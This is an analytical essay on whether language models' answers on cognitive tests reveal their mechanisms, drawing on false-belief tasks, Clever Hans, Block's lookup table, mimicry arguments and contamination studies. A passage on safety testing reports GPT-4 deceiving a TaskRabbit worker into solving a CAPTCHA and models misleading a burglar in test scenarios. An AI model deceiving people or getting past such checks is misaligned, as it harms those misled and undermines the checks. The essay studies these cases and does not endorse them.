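# Behavioral Underdetermination of Mechanism in Studies of Language Model Cognition

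## What cognition tests on language models are meant to show

Psychologists infer how people think from their answers to tests. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and drawing similar conclusions, such as that a model reasons by analogy, shares a human bias, or can keep track of what another person believes. These are conclusions about mechanism, the procedure by which a model gets from a question to its answer. In most cases, the only evidence for them is the model's answers. Different mechanisms can produce the same answers, and when they do, researchers cannot determine from the answers which one the model used. This is called behavioral underdetermination.

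### Language models as participants

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words; one common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For any text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that developers first train the model on vast amounts of text from the internet, then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of response that human raters prefer. More recent "reasoning" models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

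A researcher can test a language model by typing in a question, called the prompt, and reading the reply. The researcher can also supply the possible answers and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them, for example by checking whether "table" is more probable than "floor" after the words "Sally will look for her sandwich on the". Comparing probabilities gives a graded measure and works even with a model that was not trained to follow instructions.

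In *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, from Princeton's AI Lab, the lab's director, Tom Griffiths, compares studying language models to what cognitive scientists have done for the last 70 years, "trying to make sense of a complex system based just on its behavior". Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a participant in a psychological experiment. They gave it twelve classic vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined situation followed by a question. In the Linda problem, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the participant must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. She cannot be less likely to be a bank teller than to be both, but people tend to choose the feminist bank teller, and so did GPT-3.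 In Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7, whereas most people pick A and 4. It answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and its six mistakes were ones that people commonly make.

Binz and Schulz then changed small details. When they listed the same four cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. They also used a well-known trick question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first, and GPT-3 answered 10 cents. It gave the same answer when they wrote, nonsensically, that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat.

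GPT-3's training data may well have included the vignettes, because they come from famous experiments. In the study's preprint, Binz and Schulz (2022) conceded that vignettes could not show whether the model was reasoning successfully or repeating its training data. They therefore turned to experiments in which a program generated the prompt for each trial. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance and somewhat worse than people. It outperformed people in a game of repeated choices between two options with uncertain payoffs, but failed completely at a causal reasoning task.

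Some of GPT-3's errors did not persist in later models. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a follow-up from 2023, found that a later version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 80% of questions of the bat-and-ball type. Adding the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" reduced that to 29%. In ChatGPT the tempting errors had disappeared. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its steps in 97% of its responses, which looks like working through the problem, but a model can also reproduce a worked solution from its training data, so the better scores don't settle how it reached its answers.

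### Three explanations of a correct answer

A correct answer may come from general reasoning, memorization, or a shallow heuristic. General reasoning is a procedure that uses the structure of a problem and so works on all problems with that structure. In memorization, the model reproduces an answer because the question, or a near copy, was in its training data. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is usually called contamination. A shallow heuristic, or shortcut, is a simple rule based on surface features that gives the right answer on many items without using the structure the test is about.

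Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be mistaken. It has become the standard test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about the mental states of others. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) retell one version in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Sally puts a sandwich on the table while Anne looks on, then leaves the room. Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the table.

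A model that reasons in the general way keeps two records, one of where the sandwich is and one of where Sally thinks it is. Both start as "table". Sally then leaves, so when Anne moves the sandwich to the couch, the model changes only the first record to "couch". The question is about Sally, so the model uses her record to answer "table".

A model that has memorized a test item can answer it without keeping track of what each character believes. Psychologists have printed the Sally-Anne story in textbooks and articles since 1985, nearly always followed by its solution. When a test opens with the same sentences, the most probable continuation is the published one, in which Sally looks where she left her marble.

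Several shortcuts also produce the answer "table", such as naming the place mentioned first. Hu and colleagues describe a subtler one. In their example, someone moves a fork from the kitchen to the bedroom, and a model could pick the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. The same shortcut works for the sandwich story, since sandwiches are found on tables far more often than under couches.

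No score on this story can separate the candidates, but a score on a changed story can. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the sandwich, general reasoning gives "couch", but the memorized solution and the first-place rule still give "table". If the sandwich instead starts under the couch and Anne moves it to the table while Sally is away, general reasoning and the first-place rule both give "couch", but the rule about where sandwiches usually are gives "table". Each change exposes only some of the shortcuts, so a single altered item rarely shows which candidate is right.

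Real models need not fit any of the three descriptions neatly. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, coined the phrase "approximate retrieval" for something between memory and reasoning. Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from many texts, so it can answer a question that nobody has asked in those exact words. If a story has Priya leave a passport in a drawer and her brother move it to a suitcase while she is out, a model asked where she will look may answer "drawer" because the story resembles the many Sally-Anne stories in its training data. It would then answer a new item correctly without keeping track of anyone's beliefs. Approximate retrieval should fail as items become less similar to anything in the training data, whereas general reasoning should be unaffected.

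Kambhampati tried to use that difference. In 2023, his group gave GPT-4 planning problems such as Blocks World, which requires stacking blocks into a given arrangement, and about 30% of its plans were correct. The group then replaced the names of the actions and objects with obscure ones. The logic of the problem stayed the same and ordinary planning software could still solve it easily, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording. Kambhampati drew a broader conclusion, that nothing in the way language models are trained suggests they can do principled reasoning, but his argument for this is weaker. Keller and Eisenmann object that a network trained on a simple objective may still learn a complex procedure to meet it. They also point to later results that anyone defending the 2023 conclusion has to account for, such as gold-medal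 performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The same difficulty arises when testing people. Kambhampati's example is the job interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidate who heard it had to think, but today a good answer is mostly evidence that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, tell the date and recognize musical tones. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so simple fraud seemed unlikely. On September 12, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a report on the horse. They had found no deliberate signals and also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind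 which are at present familiar". According to Stumpf, the commission had looked for tricks, found none and recommended further investigation. He denied that it had declared the horse could think, as popular retellings often claim.

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran that investigation in October and November, and *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports the results. In one set of trials, Pfungst showed the horse cards with numerals that nobody present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. In an addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sums.

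A horse that can read and add should do equally well whether or not the person beside it knows the answer, so these trials ruled out reading and arithmetic as the source of the correct taps. They did not show how the answer reached Hans. Von Osten believed that Hans's hearing was keen enough to pick up questions spoken only inwardly. To test this, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand at its side, within hearing but out of sight. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. This ruled out hearing as the channel. The blinders upsetting him could not explain the difference either, because he wore them in both sets of trials.

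Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the signal. Questioners leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. Pfungst learned to make these movements on purpose and could produce any of the horse's answers without asking anything.

Behavior was enough to show whether Hans was calculating or watching the questioner, without anyone examining the horse's brain. The two explanations predict the same taps at an ordinary exhibition but different taps when the questioner does not know the answer. However, a control has to remove the cue completely. When Pfungst used an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, he could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered over the edge, and 72% of the answers in those trials were right. If he had counted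 them as trials without sight, he would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs.

Kambhampati sees the same Clever Hans effect when a person who knows the solution keeps prompting a model until it answers correctly, perhaps without noticing that they are steering it. This kind of cueing is easy to prevent, but contamination is harder. Pfungst could keep an answer from everyone in the courtyard when he tested the horse, whereas a researcher testing a commercial model usually has no list of what was in its training data.

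### Matching behavior and matching computation

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over what language models can do comes from two different meanings of "having" an ability. In their notation, a person observes actions *A* and infers a mental state *M* from them by some computation *f*, so that *f*(*A*) = *M*. A model given the same *A* infers *M′* by its own computation *f′*. The two meanings are behavior-matching, where *M′* = *M*, and computation-matching, where *f′* = *f*. The same computation will give the same answer, but different computations can also do so.

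A multiplication lookup table gives the same answers as a person for every pair of numbers it contains. Each time it fails, someone can add the missing entry, which raises its score without changing how it gets answers.

Hu and colleagues' other example is a robot that passes the mirror test. In this test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and holds up a mirror. A subject that reaches for its own forehead rather than the glass passes as recognizing itself. The robot passes because an engineer has programmed it with one rule, which is to move its arm to its forehead whenever there is a red dot in its sensory field. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that either the robot recognizes itself or the test was never valid for people, because the test may work well for children, who don't have that rule built in, and still be worthless for the robot.

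Requiring a model to use the same computation as humans is stricter than requiring it to reason generally. A pocket calculator multiplies by a method no schoolchild uses, but the method works for every pair of numbers that fits the display. A model could likewise reason about beliefs in a fully general way that no human shares. Hu and colleagues want evaluations to test for matching computation, which makes sense for learning about human minds from models, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know whether its reasoning is general.

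The robot also illustrates a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is named after. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, discussed such problems in a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and later in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In her example, a test of analogical reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores predict the more general ability. The same test can be valid for some test-takers and not for others. Four-year-olds are unlikely to have memorized solutions to the Sally-Anne task, whereas a language model may have learned them from published studies. A test can also fail to measure a capacity that a model does have, if the model gets items wrong because of something else the test demands, such as keeping track of a long and complicated text.

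### Why the mechanism matters to people who never look inside

The mechanism behind a model's answers matters to its users unless those answers will always be right. A test samples only a few situations, and the mechanism determines what happens in the rest. For example, an assistant drafting a message to a colleague who missed a meeting has to work out what the colleague does not yet know. A perfect score on false-belief stories is evidence that the assistant will do this well if it got the score by tracking beliefs, but not if it named the first place mentioned in each story.

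The explanation for a model's behavior matters more when the ability being tested is dangerous. To deceive someone on purpose, an agent has to aim at a false belief in the other's mind, which is why Wimmer and Perner took deception as a sign of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Thilo Hagendorff in which some of the larger models of the time, including GPT-4, carried out deception strategies in written scenarios, such as one where a burglar demands to know where something is. A model that misleads the burglar because it represents what he will come to believe might also mislead a user or an auditor, while a model that has learned from many stories in which people misdirect burglars might do it only in stories of that kind. Sensible precautions would differ between the two models, even though their transcripts would be the same.

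Safety testers routinely make this kind of inference. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) describes how METR, an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, studies behavior in the laboratory to find lasting dispositions that would also appear outside it. In METR's best-known case, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. METR's testers reported that the model had deceived the worker. Mitchell objected that the testers had prompted GPT-4 heavily, and that it was unclear whether the model could form the beliefs that lying requires.

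Some critics go further and claim that behavior is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability in the system. Rushing argues that this goes too far. In terms of probability, the rule implies that failing a behavioral test would be evidence for the very feature that is supposed to make the ability possible, which is absurd if that feature helps produce successful behavior. Rushing's argument does not refute Mitchell's objection, because it does not establish how strong any particular piece of behavior is as evidence. The TaskRabbit exchange can be evidence of a disposition to deceive and still be weak evidence, because heavy prompting would explain it nearly as well.

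## What behavior can and cannot fix in theory

How much an answer reveals about a mechanism depends on which other mechanisms would have given the same answer. Long before language models existed, philosophers and psychologists described two easily confused problems with inferring a mechanism from behavior. The first is that a finite set of answers fits many input-output functions, each of which assigns an output to every possible input. The second is that even knowing the whole function would not reveal the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that computes it.

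### Functions and algorithms

Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each of them unchanged. The obvious rule is that it returns whatever it receives, but the formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits just as well, because the product is zero for each of those inputs. Given 6, 7 and 8, the computer returns 126, 727 and 2,528, matching the formula and not the obvious rule. Infinitely many other formulas also match these eight outputs but differ from this one at 9.

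The programmer then reveals that the computer finishes by adding 2n − n instead of n, which involves steps that the original formula does not contain. In terms Buller takes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, the two procedures are weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. They would be strongly equivalent only if every intermediate state of one also corresponded to exactly one state of the other, and the states occurred in the same order.

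Testing more inputs can expose a wrong guess about the function a model computes, but it cannot distinguish mechanisms that give the same output for every possible input, such as adding n and adding 2n − n. Most disputes about language models are about functions, so more inputs can help settle them. For example, tracking beliefs and naming the first place give different answers in the story where Sally watches through the window.

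### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used the gap between function and algorithm to attack behavioral definitions of intelligence. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the test on behalf of its defenders. He dropped the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced against machines, and defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. He then argued that a machine could have this capacity without being intelligent:

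1. English has a finite number of words and a typist has a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one party contributes is a sensible thing to say at that point. A large team with enough time could list them all.
3. A simple machine could converse by searching the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the reply, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
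4. Because the list covers every remark that anyone could make, the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to all of them.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".

The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which Block supports with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant. The machine echoes its programmers in the same way. If it makes a clever pun, one of them had thought of that pun as a reply in that same conversation.

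Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagreed, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Much of that dispute is about what the word "intelligent" requires, but underdetermination requires only that different mechanisms could produce the same transcript. The machine's list contains every sensible conversation of an hour or less, including any that a thoughtful person might have in that time, so a transcript of such a conversation could have come from either the person or the machine.

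Block also did not think an intelligent system must process information as people do. If Martians turned out to be good company and good scientists but had quite different psychological mechanisms, he thought calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. His argument rules out at least one kind of mechanism and leaves many others open.

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) applies the argument to AI evaluation. Konigsberg writes that a system that reasons and a system that has memorized a lookup table can produce identical outputs, and that no behavioral test can tell them apart. That is true if the table can be any size. An actual language model has limited storage, so the claim applies to it only if the table would fit.

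### How large the table would have to be

Block considered this objection. He used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the list needs 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. This answer works for his purpose, but it gives no reason to think any real machine works this way.

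The same kind of count works for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different prompts that are 100 tokens long. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*). Even if each parameter could hold a complete entry, the table would be too large by a factor of more than 10^458, and for a model a thousand times bigger it would still be too large by a factor of more than 10^455.

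Most of those prompts are gibberish, and a table would not need to cover them. But even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 2^100 prompts, or about 10^30, several billion billion times the number of parameters. The training data could not have supplied the entries either, since a text of 300 billion tokens contains fewer than 300 billion stretches of 100 tokens.

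There are too many possible prompts for a language model to memorize, so no model is a lookup table for everything people might type into it. This argument is much weaker for any particular test. The published versions of the Sally-Anne story and their solutions would take up very little room, and a model could easily have memorized them.

It also doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut doesn't need an entry for each prompt. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looks for keywords and ranks them, with "father" above "everybody", so it may answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" If it finds no keyword, it gives a stock reply. The program can respond to any sentence, including ones nobody has written before, without understanding it. Block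 thought that a few stored conversations combined with such a "bag of tricks" might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and stop listening.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reports that some critics regard language models as little more than "stochastic look-up tables", meaning tables that return one of several stored continuations at random. The count refutes this description if it is meant literally, but not if the critics mean that a model has compressed its training data into a very large number of shallow rules.

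When a task has too many possible cases to memorize, good performance can rule out memorization, but it may not show what a network learned instead. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Most of the moves it produced were legal, and Othello has far too many possible positions for the network to memorize, so it must have learned something more compact than a list of games. It might have learned to keep track of the board, or it might have learned many partial rules about which moves tend to be legal after which others. To decide between these, the researchers had to examine the network's internal activity.

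### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone could not settle the matter. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, so two theories with different representations can predict the same behavior if they also assume different processes.

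In his proof, E is the process that encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T is the process that transforms this representation, and D is the process that turns the result into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))). A rival theory uses another kind of representation, and f translates the original kind into the rival's. The rival's encoding process produces f(E(S)). Its transformation process translates this back into the original kind, applies T and translates the result forward again. Its response process translates that result back and applies D. Each translation back cancels the translation forward before it, so the response is again D(T(E(S))).

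A rival can mimic the original only if its representation preserves every distinction the original makes and the translation back is computable. A code that recorded which letter someone saw but not how far it was tilted could not mimic a picture of the letter. Anderson argued that propositions meet this condition, because a sufficiently complete description can contain all the information in a picture.

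Anderson applied the proof to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer when the tilt was greater. Both a picture model and a propositional model can produce this result, although it looks like good evidence that people were turning a picture in their heads. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares that rotates by a small angle at each step until it is upright. In his propositional model, the letter is a list of lines, lengths and angles, and each step changes the recorded orientation by the same small angle. If a step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve steps in both models, so both predict the same reaction time.

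An obvious objection is that the rival in the proof should take longer than the original theory, because it translates, applies T and translates again where the original applies T once. Anderson answered that the rival's steps might simply be faster, and that psychologists knew too little about the brain to rule this out. He added that a rival can often skip the translations, as in the letter example, where changing one number replaces rotating a whole grid. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) objected that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

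Anderson partly conceded this point himself. Suppose people matched complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones but slowed down for complicated verbal material. A theory with one code for both could reproduce this result only by supposing that the mind works more slowly than it could when the material is verbal. Such a theory would fit the data but be hard to believe. Extra steps can therefore make mimicry implausible, though not impossible, if there is some independent reason to think we know how long a step takes. Buller argues that timing can favor one algorithm over another only if the algorithm's steps correspond systematically to kinds of brain states, so the algorithm and the brain have to be studied together.

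Reaction times have misled psychologists even about whether a process handles items one at a time. In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit was among them. Each additional digit slowed their answers, as if they were checking the list one item after another. James Townsend showed in the 1970s that a limited-capacity process that checks all the items at once can produce the same pattern. If one comparison takes 40 milliseconds at full speed, six in a row take 240 milliseconds, and so do six simultaneous comparisons that each run at a sixth of that speed.

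Response time is even less useful for studying a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a model passes its input through a series of layers before it predicts the next token. The number of layers is normally fixed, so the model does about as much computation per token on a hard problem as on an easy one. The delay that a user notices depends heavily on how busy the provider's computers are.

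Two other measures come closer to reaction time. A researcher can let a model write out intermediate steps and count the tokens before the answer, which should increase with the number of steps the procedure needs. A researcher can also demand an immediate answer and see how accuracy falls as the problems get longer, since a fixed number of layers can perform only so many operations in sequence. A model that updates a record each time someone moves the sandwich would probably do worse with twenty moves than with two, while a model that names the first place would give the same answer to both. Both measures are still subject to the mimicry problem. Developers influence how much a model writes when they train it, and the steps it writes down need not be the ones that produced its answer.

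### Why a match with people is not proof

Researchers often infer from a model's success at predicting human behavior that it works as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, identify this as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a model works as people do, its behavior should match theirs. It does not follow that a model whose behavior matches theirs works as they do, just as "all dogs are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are dogs.

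Their example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look identical and always show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Nobody can learn how the digital clock works by opening the mechanical one. It would be a mistake to infer that the digital clock needs winding because it shows the same time as the mechanical clock, which does need winding. Someone who concludes that a network contains the mechanisms of human thought because it matches human data makes the same mistake.

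Guest and Martin also found that researchers apply this reasoning selectively. Pixel changes too small for people to see can make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. If matching human behavior shows that a network sees as people do, this failure should show that it doesn't, but researchers more often conclude that the network needs different training or an additional component.

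A behavioral match can still support an explanation, to the extent that the alternatives would have made the match less likely. Guest and Martin point out that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and that it needs several good explanations to choose from.

### What a correct answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer favors one mechanism over another. It is the probability of the answer if the first mechanism is at work, divided by its probability if the second is. Multiplying the odds someone gave the two mechanisms before seeing the answer by this ratio gives the odds they should accept afterward.

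Suppose that general reasoning would answer 95% of ordinary false-belief stories correctly, and that always naming the first place mentioned in the story would do equally well. The likelihood ratio for a correct answer is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so even a hundred correct answers would not change the odds between the two explanations. Buller similarly holds that data are relevant to a choice between theories only if they give a reason to prefer one of them to another.

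The two mechanisms predict different answers on conflict items, such as the story in which Sally watches through the window. Suppose that general reasoning gets 95% of these right, while the first-place rule gets only 5% right, by accident. Each correct answer counts 19 to 1 in favor of general reasoning, and three independent ones count 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1. A skeptic who started at 100 to 1 against general reasoning should end up at about 69 to 1 in favor. Each wrong answer counts 19 to 1 in the other direction, so two right answers and one wrong one leave only 19 to 1 in favor. Pfungst's trials with numbers that the questioner did not know were conflict items for the horse, Clever Hans, so a few dozen of them gave more evidence about how he answered than years of exhibitions had.

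An item is far more informative when the first-place rule gives the wrong answer than when the rule does not apply. If the rule did not apply and the model had to guess between two places, it would be right half the time. A correct answer would then count only 1.9 to 1 against the rule, and three would count just under 7 to 1.

The multiplication also requires the items to be independent. If a researcher writes one story about a window and produces two more by changing the names, any quirk that leads the model to the right answer on one will probably do so on all three. In the worst case, the three answers provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is still 19.

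### Rivals that nobody has named

The ratio of 6,859 to 1 compares general reasoning only with the first-place rule, so it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A slightly better shortcut names the last place if the story contains a word such as "watches" and the first place otherwise. It gets the window stories right without keeping track of anyone's beliefs. If it answers 95% of them correctly, as general reasoning does, the ratio between the two is 1, however many of these stories the researcher uses.

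Suppose someone initially gives the first-place rule a probability of 90%, and general reasoning and the "watches" rule 5% each. After three correct answers to window stories, the probability of the first-place rule falls to about 0.1%, and the other two each rise to just under 50%. A researcher who had not thought of the "watches" rule would have divided the initial probability between the first-place rule and general reasoning, and would now be more than 99% sure of general reasoning.

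The calculation cannot reveal this problem, because it includes only mechanisms that someone has named. New kinds of conflict items are the best available protection. The "watches" rule fails on a story in which Sally watches television while Anne moves the sandwich, and rules that depend on seeing fail on one in which a friend telephones Sally to tell her about the move. A shortcut needs another clause to handle each new kind of story. Eventually it needs so many clauses that the model is more plausibly keeping a record of what Sally knows than storing them all, but no particular number of stories marks that point.

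### Setting the priors

When two mechanisms predict the same answers, we can choose between them only by how probable each was to begin with. Researchers who study animal behavior have long had a rule for this choice. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had watched his fox terrier learn to open a garden gate by putting its head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch. A passerby who saw only the learned behavior might have thought that the dog understood latches.

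Morgan's canon amounts to assigning a higher prior to explanations that use lower mental faculties. Applied to language models, it would favor memory and shortcuts over general reasoning whenever both fit the behavior. But Morgan based his ranking on evolution, in which he took the higher faculties to have developed out of the lower ones. Language models have no such history, and what is simple for an animal may not be simple for them. Reciting a textbook page word for word is beyond a dog, but it can be easier for a language model than a short piece of reasoning. Memorization deserves a high prior when a test item has been on the internet for years, because the item is likely to be in the training data, not because Morgan ranked memory below reasoning. That reason does not apply to a newly written item. Morgan himself later added that his canon does not apply where there is independent evidence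 that the animal has the higher faculty.

When behavior fits several mechanisms, choosing the simplest is not a safe way to decide between them. In Sternberg's experiment, people took equally long wherever the digit was in the list, which suggests that they kept checking to the end even after finding it. Buller infers that the brain does not always use the most efficient procedure, and concludes that nobody should prefer a theory of thinking just because its algorithm is more elegant. Standards of simplicity can also conflict. Anderson found that parsimony favored a single code for words and pictures, because one set of laws would cover both, but efficiency favored several codes, each suited to its material. For a language model, the first-place rule is the simplest explanation of success on one false-belief story, but if the model succeeds on a thousand varied stories, the simplest explanation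 may be that it tracks beliefs.

Better priors come from facts about how a model was made. Its developers may know whether a test was in the training data, and experiments on smaller networks can show which procedures a given design tends to learn. Kodner and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which networks of different designs learned from the same ambiguous examples, but some learned a rule based on hierarchical structure and others one based on linear order.

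How much the priors matter depends on the test. Someone who starts at even odds and someone who starts at 100 to 1 against general reasoning will both prefer it to the first-place rule after three independent conflict items. But if all their stories were about windows, they will still disagree about the "watches" rule just as much as they did at the start.

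## Tests with newly written items

A model cannot recall the answer to a question first written after its developers collected the training data. Researchers who suspect memorization therefore write new items and test whether the model answers them correctly. How much a correct answer rules out depends on what is new about the item, which may be only the names in a story or a whole problem that nobody has ever solved.

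### Looking for contamination

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a test is to search its training data for the items. Developers often do this before training and delete any text that shares a long run of words with a test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, mention a looser filter that also deletes texts close in meaning to a test item. A word-for-word search will miss paraphrases and web pages that explain how to solve such items without quoting one.

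Outsiders can search a model's training data only if the developer publishes it, and OpenAI did not publish the data for its GPT models. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) therefore consider it impossible to measure how much of a given test was in those models' training data. OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. One of the question sets Shapira and colleagues used comes from BIG-bench.

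When the training data are secret, one method is to give the model the first half of a published item and see whether it continues the item word for word. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training, because the wording would be very hard to guess. A failure proves little, because the model may have learned the answer without memorizing the wording. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a related study in which GPT-4 could accurately generate entries from five of seven public data sets. A more sensitive method measures the probability that a model assigns to the text of a test, but the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Shapira and colleagues tested did not provide probabilities.

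Comparing scores on old and new items requires only the model's answers, so it works on closed models too. But the new items may also be harder. Shapira and colleagues noticed that the older a set of social reasoning questions was, the higher the best model scored on it. Models had more chances to see the older sets, but researchers also make newer sets harder on purpose. Fodor reports that GPT-4's accuracy on physics questions fell from 65% on public items to 26% on freshly generated ones, and takes this as a measure of contamination. The drop measures contamination only if the generated questions were no harder than the public ones.

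### Matched arithmetic problems

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tried hard to make the old and new items equally difficult. The old items were GSM8k, a set of 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024 the best models answered over 95% of them correctly. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from any language model. In one of them, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would earn him $24.

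The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem where the two answers differed. They also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, because models do worse with large numbers. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

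Between April and July 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested dozens of models on GSM8k and on the new problems. The largest drop on the new problems was 8%. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8k, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that some models had partly memorized it.

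Even the models with large gaps between their scores on old and new problems were not mainly reciting answers. Phi-2, a small model with a 6% drop, still solved more than half of the new problems. Suppose a model solves 66% of the old problems and 60% of the new ones. If it can also work out 60% of the old problems, the other 6 points must come from memorized answers to the 40% it cannot work out, so it has memorized about 15% of those.

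A model without a gap may still have seen the test, because a model that can solve every problem gains nothing from having memorized some. Zhang and colleagues think this happened with the strongest models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test from the training data for that model alone.

GSM1k provides less evidence about shortcuts, because the old and new problems require the same four operations in the same kind of story. A model that chose its operations from cue words such as "each" and "left" would do about equally well on both sets.

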